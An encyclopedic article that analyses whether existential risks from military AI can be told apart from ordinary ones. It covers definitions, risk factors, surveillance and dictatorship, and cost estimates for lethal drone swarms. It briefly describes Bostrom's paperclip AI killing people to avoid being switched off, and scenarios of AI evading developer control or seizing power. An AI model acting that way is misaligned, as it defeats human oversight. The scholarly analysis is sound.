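# Existential and ordinary risks from military AI: whether the line between them holds, and where surveillance, dictatorship and power shifts belong

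## What do "existential", "catastrophic" and "ordinary" mean for military AI?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces or intelligence services use. The term covers both software that schedules repairs and weapons that pick their own targets, and people disagree about what kind of danger it poses. Researchers who study threats to humanity's survival ask whether military AI could help cause human extinction or an irreversible loss of freedom, which they call existential risks. Lawyers, human rights groups and scholars of strategy mostly ask whether a strike was lawful, whose rights a surveillance system violates, or which state gains power over which. The risks they study are ordinary compared with extinction, though the harm can be enormous.

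Can anyone defend a line between existential and ordinary risks from military AI, and on what grounds? On which side of that line do surveillance, dictatorship and shifts in the balance of power between states belong?

Part of the difficulty is that philosophers, legislators and arms-control researchers use "existential" and "catastrophic" in different senses, and that "military AI" covers very different machines.

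### The kinds of military AI

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that nobody should criticise or regulate military "AI" as a single category, because an objection to one system often doesn't apply to another. For example, face-recognition software may produce biased or false matches, while a program that transcribes and translates intercepted speech may flag a harmless local expression as a threat. Claims about catastrophe should also specify the system, since a false missile warning could contribute to a war, whereas a bad maintenance forecast grounds some aircraft.

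Logistics is the least dramatic military use of AI and probably among the most common. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who expected most military algorithms to serve areas such as logistics and training rather than the battlefield. The US military used a program called DART to plan transport and supplies as early as the first Gulf War, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, claimed that DART alone had repaid thirty years of spending on AI. In 2026, Wood and colleagues give the most detail on predictive maintenance, in which software combines engine temperatures, airframe stresses and weather exposure with old repair logs to estimate which part will fail next.

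Wood and colleagues cite MetaConstellation, a platform from the American company Palantir, as an example of AI for intelligence analysis. It merges data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Image-recognition models then pick out vehicles and buildings, language models search the text, and an analyst can ask the system questions in plain English. Palantir says the platform also alerts users when conditions they have set in advance are met.

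Decision-support systems recommend targets or courses of action to a human who decides. Palantir's Titan, two of which the US Army received in 2025, is a truck with the computing power to help find targets without a connection to the cloud. The best-known case is Lavender, which the Israel Defense Forces have used. According to press interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, cited by Wood and colleagues, Lavender gives each person a risk score based on phone and messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and marks those with the highest scores for possible lethal attack.

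Maas and colleagues add early warning and cyber operations, two fields that matter a good deal for catastrophe. In early warning, software searches sensor data for signs of an incoming attack. In cyber operations, it looks for weak points in computer networks, either to fix them or to break in. Armed forces classify much of their newest technology, and Wood and colleagues admit that parts of their survey rest on educated guesswork. Even for products with public names, much of the available description is the manufacturer's marketing.

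An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human decisions once a person has activated it. The Turkish broadcaster A News notes that a remotely piloted drone may leave every such decision to its operator, and that some autonomous weapons contain no AI. Dozens of navies have for years relied on automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. AI lets autonomous weapons work in less predictable surroundings. In 2025 the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones was offering a "Last Mile module" that keeps a drone on its target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. Wood and colleagues hesitate to call such a drone properly autonomous, because in many missions a human has already chosen the target and the module only completes the attack. In a more ambitious use of AI, the German company Helsing had its Centaur software fly a Gripen fighter in a mock air battle against a human pilot,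 while another human supervised on board.

### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its best-known form. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorted risks by scope, meaning how many people a harm reaches, and by intensity, meaning how badly it affects each of them. That gives six boxes, which he filled with examples:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
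| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom treats probability separately from the categories in his grid. An existential risk can therefore be very unlikely, while a harm that happens every day may belong in another category. When some people dismiss an existential risk as far-fetched and others insist on the label, the first group is often talking about how likely the outcome is and the second about how bad it would be.

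Bostrom later extended the scale of scope to cover future generations. Vold and Harris (2021) explain in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* that his newer version reserves "existential" for harms that affect all or almost all future generations and cause either death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. A disaster that harms everyone alive but not later generations no longer qualifies.

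Another philosopher, Toby Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as the risk of such a catastrophe. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Precipice* (2020), he explained "potential" as the set of all futures that human choices could still bring about, some of them extremely good. A catastrophe is existential if it permanently shrinks that set to a small and poor remainder.

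Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, distinguishes three ways this could happen. In extinction, no humans remain. In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but civilisation is permanently lost. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation continues in a terrible form from which it cannot escape. Dystopia is the most relevant to surveillance and dictatorship, since either could permanently prevent a better future without killing many people.

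Whether a catastrophe counts as existential depends largely on whether it is unrecoverable. In the entry on existential catastrophe at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, a collapse of civilisation must be both global and irreversible to qualify. If it is global but people can rebuild, it is a global catastrophe instead. Anyone who calls an outcome existential is therefore forecasting whether people could recover, perhaps over centuries, and there is no direct historical test of such a forecast.

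Not everyone accepts such a broad definition. Vold and Harris report that most scholars in the field count extinction as existential, but they found only one author who limits the term to extinction. Some also include a global collapse of civilisation, and others include suffering on an astronomical scale. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys four broad approaches and warns that the arguments for preferring one definition to another are often far from conclusive.

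The United States Congress, however, chose the narrow meaning, defining existential risk in the U.S. Code (2022) as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would fall outside that definition because people would still be alive under it, but for Ord it would be a standard example. People who agree on every fact about such a regime can therefore still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe.

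### Global catastrophic risk

Global catastrophic risk is the wider category. It covers very large harm across much of the world that humanity could still survive and recover from. Authors differ on how large the harm must be.

Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic, who edited an essay collection presented on the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* site, made an early attempt to define a global catastrophe. A disaster that caused 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, such as an influenza pandemic, would qualify even if some region of the world escaped it. One that caused 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, such as a major earthquake, would not. They saw no need for an exact cut-off between those points, which differ by a factor of a thousand.

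The gap matters little for most subjects in the field. An asteroid large enough to worry anyone in this literature, for example, would kill far more than 10 million people. But it matters for weapons, as Maas and colleagues noticed, because a plausible war or attack might kill several hundred thousand people, or a few million, which falls inside the gap. They therefore set a working threshold of at least one million deaths, within minutes to several years, across at least several regions of the world. They concede that any such number is open to challenge.

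Others use a much higher threshold. According to Gizmodo, the Global Priorities Project, a research group, sets it at events that would kill about a tenth of the world's population (roughly 800 million people today) or have a comparable impact. Ord mentions a similar threshold and says at least one event, the Black Death, may have reached it. The plague killed between a quarter and a half of the people of Europe, and perhaps one in ten worldwide. European civilisation did not collapse, so he does not count the plague as having posed an existential risk.

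Congress defines global catastrophic risks without numbers, as events consequential enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". California's 2025 law on advanced AI models, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a very low threshold for a "catastrophic risk": more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than one billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which includes much of what the US military might do with such a model.

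If a war fought largely with autonomous drones killed two million people on three continents, Maas and colleagues would call it a global catastrophe. Bostrom and Cirkovic's two figures would not settle whether it was one, and on deaths alone it would fall far short of the Global Priorities Project's threshold of a tenth of humanity. It would exceed the death threshold in California's statute many thousands of times over, yet lawful American participation in it would not count under that statute. Readers therefore learn very little from the label "catastrophic" unless the author gives the threshold. This matters in practice because the Californian law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk", and they may well use the term in a sense that no scholar of global catastrophe would recognise.

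### Risk factors

Some things make a catastrophe more likely without being one. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* entry (2022) defines an existential risk factor as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor as anything that lowers it.

The usual example is a war between great powers. Write E for an existential catastrophe and W for such a war. The war is a risk factor if it makes E more likely than it would otherwise have been:

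P(E | W) > P(E | no W)

The inequality is not quite enough on its own, since it would also hold for a mere warning sign. The war has to do some of the causing. It could do so by several routes, and if E is allowed only one main cause in each case, the routes add up:

P(E | W) = P(E through nuclear weapons | W) + P(E through an engineered pandemic | W) + P(E through advanced AI | W) + …

Suppose, for illustration, that a war raised the chance of extinction through an engineered pandemic from one in a thousand to three in a thousand. The war would then have added two in a thousand, even if no army had intended to release a disease. *Great power conflict*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%, though only as a best current guess. That estimate leaves out any risk that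 war would add indirectly by making other dangers worse.

Much of the concern about military AI is about indirect risks like this. Vold and Harris distinguish what they call structural risks, which arise when a technology changes the political or military environment around it, from deliberate misuse and from accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. An early-warning program that leaves less time for a decision in a crisis harms nobody by itself, but it is a risk factor if it makes nuclear war more likely. The two camps dispute, among other things, how far a risk factor deserves to be called "existential".

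### Ordinary risk

"Ordinary" has no standard definition in this field. A workable one is harm that existing law covers, so that a court, commander or investigator has rules for judging it.

In armed conflict, those rules come mainly from international humanitarian law, and three of them govern most questions about an attack. Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires the parties to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target again or choosing another time or weapon.

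These rules apply whatever the technology. A commander who receives a name from a program like Lavender still has to establish that the person is a lawful target, weigh the family and neighbours who may die in the strike, and verify what they feasibly can. As A News notes, existing humanitarian law also applies to autonomous weapons, although states have yet to agree on a dedicated treaty. But the International Committee of the Red Cross, the traditional guardian of this body of law, has warned that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes compliance difficult. An officer who does not know exactly what a weapon will strike, or when, can hardly weigh the harm to people nearby.

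Outside armed conflict, the main standard is human rights law, which protects life, privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly, among other things. If an intelligence service tracks protesters with face-recognition software, a court can ask whether the service had a legal basis and whether the intrusion was necessary. Human rights law still applies during war, but humanitarian law then provides the more specific rules on whom an army may attack.

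"Catastrophic" describes the size of a harm, "existential" adds its permanence, and "ordinary" here describes its place in the law, so one event can be both ordinary and catastrophic. The imagined drone war with two million dead would meet Maas and colleagues' threshold for a global catastrophe, but it would also be ordinary, because every strike in it would fall under the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

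Bostrom's grid classes genocide, one of the gravest crimes in international law, as a "local" risk, which shows how badly the vocabulary can mislead. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, accuses existential risk studies of a "stunning lack of attention" to research and human rights work on genocide, and partly blames the field's narrow terminology. As evidence, it cites nearly 44,000 results for "genocide" in the academic database JSTOR, against just over 100 for "existential risk". Those counts show only that the literature on genocide is much older and larger. The complaint about terminology is stronger. "Local" means only that others survive, and the grid puts genocide in the same "terminal" column as extinction because the loss is as complete for the people it kills.

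## What could a line between existential and ordinary risk be based on?

Kasirzadeh (2024) writes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that people who separate existential risks from AI's other dangers usually do so by scope and severity. One of her examples is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who told CNN in 2023 that his concerns differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a critic of AI's present harms, and that he did not find hers "existentially serious".

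Severity, however, combines how much harm is done with whether anyone can undo it. One often occurs without the other, so size and permanence are separate tests. The line could also depend on whether the AI caused the catastrophe or only made it more likely, and on whether it acted beyond human control or people used it as a tool.

### Size of the harm

The best argument for basing the line on size is that people can measure it. A legislator can write a number of deaths or dollars into a statute, and an investigator can later check whether an event reached it, without either of them having to forecast the distant future.

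A permanent world dictatorship is the hardest case for a test based on size, because it might kill very few people. If size means deaths, the Black Death ranks far above a bloodless seizure of world power, even though Europe recovered from the plague and a permanent dictatorship would never end.

A defender of the size test could also count lost freedom as harm. Eight billion people living under a dictator for ten years would be an enormous harm. But most of the total would then depend on how long the regime lasts, so the defender would be relying on permanence rather than size.

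### Permanence

The best reason to base the line on permanence is that after an unrecoverable disaster, people can't rebuild cities, prosecute commanders or change the law, as they can after other disasters, so every later generation bears the loss. This is why Ord can put extinction and inescapable dystopia in the same category.

The trouble is that permanence is rarely certain. Suppose a world dictatorship has a one in ten chance of falling. Taken strictly, the permanence test gives no verdict on that regime until it has either fallen or outlasted everyone. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, proposed a definition based on expected value instead, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. To see how this helps, give an open future a value of 100 and a future under the dictatorship a value of 5, and assume that an overthrow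 would restore everything. Once the regime takes power, the expected value is:

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5

The world loses about 85% of its expected value that day, even if the regime later ends by luck. Greaves tentatively suggests that, on the best understanding of "potential", losing potential and losing expected value are equivalent in theory.

The drawback is that the classification now depends on someone's estimate of the chance of overthrow. If that chance were six in ten, the expected value would be 62, and the arithmetic doesn't show whether a loss of 38 points is enough to count as existential.

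Partial losses are harder still to classify. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research group Forethought, argues against sorting futures into two kinds, partly because different groups may end up dividing the world's resources among themselves. It also argues that values, institutions and the distribution of resources could become locked in this century. If an army equipped with AI let one state permanently annex its neighbour while the rest of the world stayed free, the conquered nation's loss would be permanent, as a single civilian's death is, but most of humanity's future would remain open. Permanence alone would therefore class too many losses as existential, so anyone who uses it also has to say how much of the future must be lost.

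### Causal role

Calling military AI a risk factor lets people take it seriously without claiming that a drone could end humanity. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that already documented effects of AI could make known existential risks more likely, even if nobody ever builds human-level general AI. They also treat anything that weakens humanity's ability to respond to a catastrophe as a risk factor. In one of their examples, rivalry over AI makes cooperation between states harder, rewards cutting corners on safety, and raises the chance of armed conflict.

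The distinction also shows where to intervene. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) ask how an extinction risk starts causing damage, how it grows to global scale and how it reaches everyone. The defences at these three stages are prevention, response and resilience, respectively. If faulty warning software started a nuclear war, the software would belong only to the first stage. Better testing might prevent the war, but it would not help survivors get food if war broke out anyway.

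A false nuclear alarm also shows the weakness of this test. Suppose a program misreads a sensor, an officer believes it, a president launches, the warheads burn cities, and hunger later causes many of the deaths. The direct cause is unclear, because anyone who describes the chain in enough detail can call nearly every link a mere factor, including the warheads.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "risk". Kasirzadeh points out that people use it for an unwanted event, the cause of that event, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its consequence. Someone who says that warning software "is an existential risk" may mean that it could cause an existential catastrophe. A critic who takes this to mean that the software itself would be the catastrophe will find the claim absurd.

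A danger that comes early in the chain of causes can still be a major one. Warning software that added one in a thousand to the chance of extinction would matter more than a direct cause that added one in a million.

### Who acts

For some people on early internet forums, "AI risk" meant an AI that acts for itself. On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, the post *Near-Term Risk* discussed a talk by the novelist Daniel Suarez about drones that could kill without a human decision. Suarez warned that such drones would let a few people gain great power. The post added that a tyrant with a robot army would not have to persuade anyone, because drones can't mutiny as soldiers can. *Near-Term Risk* found no organisation working on the political dangers of "near-term tool AI". Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied existential risk from AI, was concerned with artificial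 general intelligence.

One commenter thought that calling these drones an AI risk was "a slight abuse of the term", because the term referred to AI smarter than humans. The commenter thought the problem was that people had given the drones too much power, and that even a dumb AI would be dangerous if somebody connected it to nuclear warheads. Another commenter suggested "(weak) AI risk". The author had already removed the phrase, fearing that readers would otherwise ignore the message. Other comments on LessWrong linked to the discussion on 1 July 2013.

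Not everyone followed this narrow usage. *Killer Robots and Theories of Truth*, a LessWrong post from about the same time, connected work on "AI risk" with military robots, even though superintelligent AI might be decades away. In about 2017 Kyle Bogosian wrote on the EA Forum that worries over AI risks had led many people to fear autonomous weapons, although he opposed spending effort on a ban. These few forum posts show that the boundary was partly a convention about which problems belonged to a particular community, but they can't show how common either usage was.

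The convention is defensible because a system beyond control might resist every attempt to correct it, whereas a tool stops when its users stop. Those users also grow old, quarrel and fear punishment. The remedies differ too, since engineers have to make an AI controllable, while courts and parliaments have to restrain the people who use it.

In Bostrom's thought experiment, which Kasirzadeh retells, a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might kill people to stop them switching it off, or turn their bodies into more paperclips. In a variation, the AI cannot plan and an intelligence agency is in charge. The AI breaks into foreign networks, manipulates the news and finds opponents, while officials decide when to strike and when to hide. If they succeed permanently, everyone outside the agency has lost all say over the future, just as they would have under a disobedient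 machine, even though humans gave the orders.

Whether a human or a machine acts helps in choosing a remedy, but it is a poor guide to whether the outcome is existential. Someone might defend the distinction by arguing that human rulers eventually fall. Perhaps they do, but that argument is about how long the outcome lasts, and it would apply equally to a machine that people could later switch off.

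### Slow routes to catastrophe

Assessing harms one at a time may be a mistake. Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the *decisive* hypothesis, superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends in human extinction or irreversible decline. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

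On the accumulative route, many AI systems do limited damage in different places, and the damage spreads through links between the economy, politics and the armed forces. Kasirzadeh gives the example of a government that expands surveillance, meets resistance from its citizens and responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. Several such processes reinforce one another, and society becomes less able to correct itself. Eventually it collapses after a shock it would once have survived. In the decisive case, a single superintelligent system causes the harm, its influence quickly reaches everything, and nothing counteracts it.

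Her illustration, set in 2040, is called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and people can no longer tell real documents from fake ones. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers the emergency response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars, in which states may use AI without legal limits. Military AI appears mostly at the end of the scenario, after the institutions that might have restrained it have failed.

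Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic supports her claim that a shock can travel fast, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible. It is also an awkward example, because societies did recover from the disruption.

The idea of a slow existential catastrophe is older than her paper. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) traces it to Bostrom's 2002 essay, which described a "whimper" that slowly erodes humanity's core values. Kasirzadeh adds an account of how harms that people usually treat as ethical issues could lead to such a catastrophe.

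*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) welcomes the attention to society but finds gradual scenarios "rather unlikely", partly because they assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. The MISTER story is open to this objection, because a society that can't keep its grids running may also struggle to keep building and powering AI.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, offers a related account. A threat model examines one particular mechanism by which something could go badly wrong, and a polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales assumes a world much like today's, in which no single actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI pursues its goals without limit. He then makes three claims, which he labels HARMS, INTERACTION and CATASTROPHE. AI will cause several distinct harms, the harms together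 will be much worse than their sum, and the total could be an existential catastrophe. Writing H for harm, the middle claim for two harms A and B is:

H(A and B together) ≫ H(A alone) + H(B alone)

Bales's main reason is that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies use up staff and money, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Wealthy people can buy protection and so have less reason to act, while disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. A single cyberattack, such as the WannaCry attack that cost Britain's health service £92 million, is an ordinary harm. Bales worries about a society that suffers such attacks often and can no longer respond competently.

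He sees three ways this could end in existential catastrophe. Power could become extremely concentrated, with autonomous militaries and surveillance keeping autocrats in place. Because anyone who refused would lose to competitors, people could hand over so many decisions to AI that nobody steered society any longer. Or AI systems could seize power more easily because powerful people had already given them much of it.

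Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, but Bales's model also allows for a state with far too much control, which makes it more useful for judging surveillance and dictatorship. Bales claims only that the model is plausible enough to deserve study. He deliberately leaves out offsetting benefits, such as better cyber defence, so the model does not estimate how likely these outcomes are.

One objection to both accounts is that they could make almost any harm count as existential. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025), for example, uses the accumulative view to include declining shared prosperity and impaired learning among existential risks, on the ground that their effects may cascade into catastrophe. Someone could use the same reasoning to link a biased hiring program or a botched drone strike to the end of civilisation in five or six steps.

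Kasirzadeh's own conditions are the best reply. She restricts the hypothesis to "critically significant" social risks and says that not every social risk has existential implications. The harms must also weaken society as a whole and cross a threshold, and a trigger must then cause an unrecoverable collapse. A biased hiring program meets none of these conditions unless someone can show the links between its harms and such a collapse.

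That answers the charge in principle, but Kasirzadeh leaves the setting of thresholds to later work, so no one can yet use it to sort real cases. Until someone sets them, anyone who claims that a particular harm accumulates into an existential one should have to show that it does. A more modest option is to treat accumulative risk as a separate kind that deserves sustained attention alongside existential risk, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) does. Kasirzadeh herself allows a weaker version of her own view, in which the build-up leads to a catastrophe that need not be existential.

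### Five cases

The table applies the four tests to five imagined cases. In the nuclear case, an AI warning system has reported missiles that don't exist, and the officers on duty have not yet decided whether to believe it.

| Case | Size | Permanence | Causal role | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mistaken strike kills twelve civilians | Ordinary | Ordinary: final for the dead, not for humanity | Ordinary: causes the deaths, with no clear path to extinction | Ordinary: an officer approved it |
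| A drone swarm kills 100,000 people | Catastrophic for some authors only | Ordinary: humanity can recover | Risk factor, if it could start a wider war | Ordinary: people launched it |
| A false nuclear alarm | No harm yet | Unknown until the officers decide | Risk factor | Ordinary: people decide whether to fire |
| Nationwide AI surveillance | Millions watched, perhaps few killed | Ordinary while courts or voters can end it | Risk factor for lasting dictatorship | Ordinary: a government runs it |
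| A permanent world dictatorship | Everyone affected, perhaps few killed | Existential | Existential: it is the catastrophe | Ordinary: people rule |

Only the mistaken strike gets the same answer in every column. The swarm attack passes California's death threshold but not the one Maas and colleagues set.

The last column is "ordinary" throughout, so a test based on who acts would put a permanent world dictatorship in the same class as a botched air strike. The test would also class the swarm attack as existential if the swarm had stopped obeying its operators, killed the same 100,000 people and then run out of power, even though the deaths and the prospects of recovery would be unchanged.

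Before the officers decide whether to fire, only causal role gives a definite reason to worry about the false alarm. The size and permanence of the harm aren't clear until they have dismissed the alarm or fired, which is too late for whoever chooses the software.

Surveillance is the least settled case. If the line is based on permanence, surveillance counts as an ordinary risk because courts or voters can still end it. But a government can use the same cameras and phone records to intimidate judges and track the opposition. Anyone applying this test therefore has to recheck the classification as courts and elections change, even if the software stays the same.

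## Could autonomous weapons alone cause a global catastrophe?

In 2020 Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on dangerous technologies, argued on the EA Forum that some autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction. He meant small flying drones that each find and kill one person, as in the institute's film *Slaughterbots*.

His definition of a weapon of mass destruction depends on how many people it takes to do the killing. With rifles, tanks or aircraft, deaths rise roughly in line with the number of people fighting. A weapon of mass destruction lets one person kill many others without an army. A nuclear warhead does this, and so would a container full of drones that needed no pilots.

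Aguirre was also concerned about autonomous weapons partly because they could start a war that turns nuclear and because a treaty on them would set a precedent for more advanced AI. But only his claim about mass destruction implies that the drones could cause a catastrophe by themselves.

### The price of a million deaths

Aguirre assumed that mass production could bring the price of a drone down to $100, that half the drones would succeed, and that delivery would double the cost:

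$100 ÷ 0.5 = $200 per death

$200 × 2 = $400 per death

$400 × 100,000 deaths = $40 million

For comparison, he cited an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on downtown San Francisco would kill about 200,000 people. A nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, on top of billions spent on development. He thought enough drones to kill 100,000 people could plausibly fit in one forty-foot shipping container, which would be safe to transport and hard to detect.

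*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at a million deaths, so a hundred thousand deaths would not qualify. At Aguirre's rates, killing a million people would take two million drones and cost $400 million, which many governments could afford.

Aguirre's assumptions look optimistic from an attacker's point of view. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* puts the price of the autonomous drones Ukraine has developed at about $500. In Ukraine, a module that only guides a drone through the last part of its flight costs $50 to $100, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, which summarises a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. The module alone may therefore cost as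 much as Aguirre's whole drone.

The success rate is harder to check, but Ukraine's figures for April 2026 allow a rough comparison. Its commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that Ukrainian drones flew nearly 357,000 combat missions that month and struck over 160,700 verified targets, according to *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones*. That is a success rate of 45%, close to Aguirre's half, but a target may be a truck or an empty dugout rather than a soldier. President Volodymyr Zelensky put Russia's losses for the month at over 35,000 soldiers killed or badly wounded, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Сирський*. That is about ten missions per casualty.

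That ratio could be wrong in either direction. Some of the missions were probably reconnaissance, and counting them makes drones look less deadly than they are. Artillery and other weapons caused some of the casualties, which makes drones look deadlier than they are. The casualties also include the wounded. Still, ten drones per death is a useful alternative to Aguirre's two.

| Assumptions | Drones for a million deaths | Cost, doubled for delivery |
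|---|---|---|
| Aguirre: $100 a drone, two drones per death | 2 million | $400 million |
| $500 a drone, two drones per death | 2 million | $2 billion |
| $500 a drone, ten drones per death | 10 million | $10 billion |

Even $10 billion is within reach of a large military power, so money alone would not prevent such an attack.

### Getting the drones to their victims

One commenter who replied to Aguirre doubted that the drones could reach enough people. Drones that cost $100 had a range of only about 100 metres, the commenter wrote. Consumer models could fly one to eight kilometres, but they cost several hundred or several thousand dollars and carried no explosives or targeting computer. The commenter guessed that the drones would fly at 20 kilometres an hour, so those released from one container would need half an hour to reach people ten kilometres away, and by then the explosions would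 have alerted the city.

The commenter also pointed out that most people are indoors or in vehicles at any given time, and that the drones' batteries would soon run out. People could protect themselves with helmets, umbrellas or cricket bats, and cities could put light roofs over pavements or install devices that shoot drones down. An attacker who used several containers would have to coordinate them, perhaps while the defenders jammed the radio links. The commenter thought that building hundreds of thousands of drones was an industrial project beyond any terrorist group, and that it was unrealistic to expect an army to build them and then lose them to terrorists.

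If small drones can fly two kilometres, those launched from a container in the middle of a city can reach an area of about 12.6 square kilometres. In a city as dense as Paris, with some 20,000 people per square kilometre, about 250,000 people live in that area, most of them behind walls. An attacker who wanted to kill a million people would need many such sites in many cities.

Aguirre replied that this analysis was speculative. It assumed that attackers would improve little while defenders protected every vulnerable place, and it covered only drones, not other possible autonomous weapons. Even if the defences worked, he said, their expense and the fear of attack would be serious burdens. He agreed that small states were a greater danger than terrorists acting alone, but noted that states sell and lose weapons. China and Turkey were already exporting drones to conflict zones. The commenter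 answered that anyone who expects attackers to improve should expect the same of defenders.

The war in Ukraine has since provided some evidence on both sides. Ukrainian analysts found a small Nvidia computer for AI decision-making software in Russia's V2U drone, which can select and attack targets after launch, according to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026). The commenter had doubted that anyone was publicly developing such drones. V2U drones recovered in late 2025 no longer had the communications equipment that an operator would need, so jamming is little use against them.

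Range has also improved. Online.UA's *Ukraine plans to produce over 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) reports that Ukraine's drones had created a strike zone up to 20 kilometres deep by January 2026. But drones that can fly that far with a useful explosive charge are bulkier than the palm-sized ones in the film, so a container would hold far fewer of them.

Defences have also improved, but they take many troops and much equipment. Syrskyi said that Russia was urgently adding 4 regiments, 24 battalions and 162 batteries, outside its approved plans, to counter Ukrainian strike drones. Few cities at peace have comparable defences, so a surprise attack on civilians would meet weaker defences than an attack at the front.

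Walls still give people some protection from small drones. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack on warehouses near the village of Borysivka, where Ukrainian troops believed a Russian drone crew was hiding. Two ordinary drones failed because of jamming. The pilots then locked a semi-autonomous Bumblebee drone onto one of the buildings. It dived without further guidance, hit the outer wall and exploded, but it was not clear whether anyone inside was hurt. A smaller drone built to kill one person in the open would do even less against a block of flats.

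### Turchin's four conditions

Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, takes the common objections to the idea of catastrophic drone swarms and turns each into a condition that would have to hold. His abstract gives four:

1. Artificial general intelligence arrives late compared with narrow AI and manufacturing.
2. Drones become very cheap to make, at less than one dollar each.
3. Defences against drones lag behind the drones.
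4. Armed forces around the world come to treat swarms as a strategic offensive weapon that can kill civilians.

The first condition is that someone can build huge swarms before superintelligent AI appears, because otherwise the AI would be the more important danger. The price limit comes from a simple model with a rounded-up world population of ten billion, in which each drone kills one person and then destroys itself. At $30 each, the price of a small camera drone in 2018, killing everyone would cost $300 billion even if no drone failed. Turchin thinks a superpower would spend at most $100 billion, or $10 per drone. Elsewhere in the paper, he says the price may need to be as low as $1. He adds that the drones would need a range of more than a thousand kilometres, perhaps with the help of larger carrier drones.

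These conditions are much stricter than a million deaths would require, because Turchin uses "global catastrophic risk" for something that could reach almost the whole surface of the Earth and kill nearly everyone. Drones at $500 each would be cheap enough to kill a million people but too expensive for a catastrophe on that scale, so the one-dollar condition is far too strict for a threshold of a million deaths.

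Turchin puts the chance of human extinction through drone swarms at about 1%, but gives no calculation. He thinks drones are much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe in a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons. Maas and colleagues cite other work in which Turchin and Denkenberger expect large drone armies to cause broad instability rather than destruction on a global scale.

His paper also suggested that armies might be able to build tens of billions of small drones in the 2020s. Production is far below that level, and the price of a $500 drone is not falling toward one dollar. The fourth condition does not hold either, at least in Ukraine, where both armies use their drones mainly against each other's forces, although Russian drones have also killed civilians. The third condition partly holds, since many drones still get through despite the new units both sides have formed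 to stop them.

### Production limits and the war in Ukraine

Maas and colleagues concluded that autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, partly because nobody made enough suitable drones. They cited a 2019 estimate by Janes, a defence information company, that countries would buy more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Consumers bought about five million drones in 2020, but these were not weapons. Manufacturers could make very small drones in larger numbers, but these would probably lack the power and payload to do much more than reconnaissance.

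They allowed that attacks on a catastrophic scale might become possible if factories that made civilian drones all switched to weapons, and that states that expected to fight an equally strong opponent might produce far more weapons than anyone was producing at the time.

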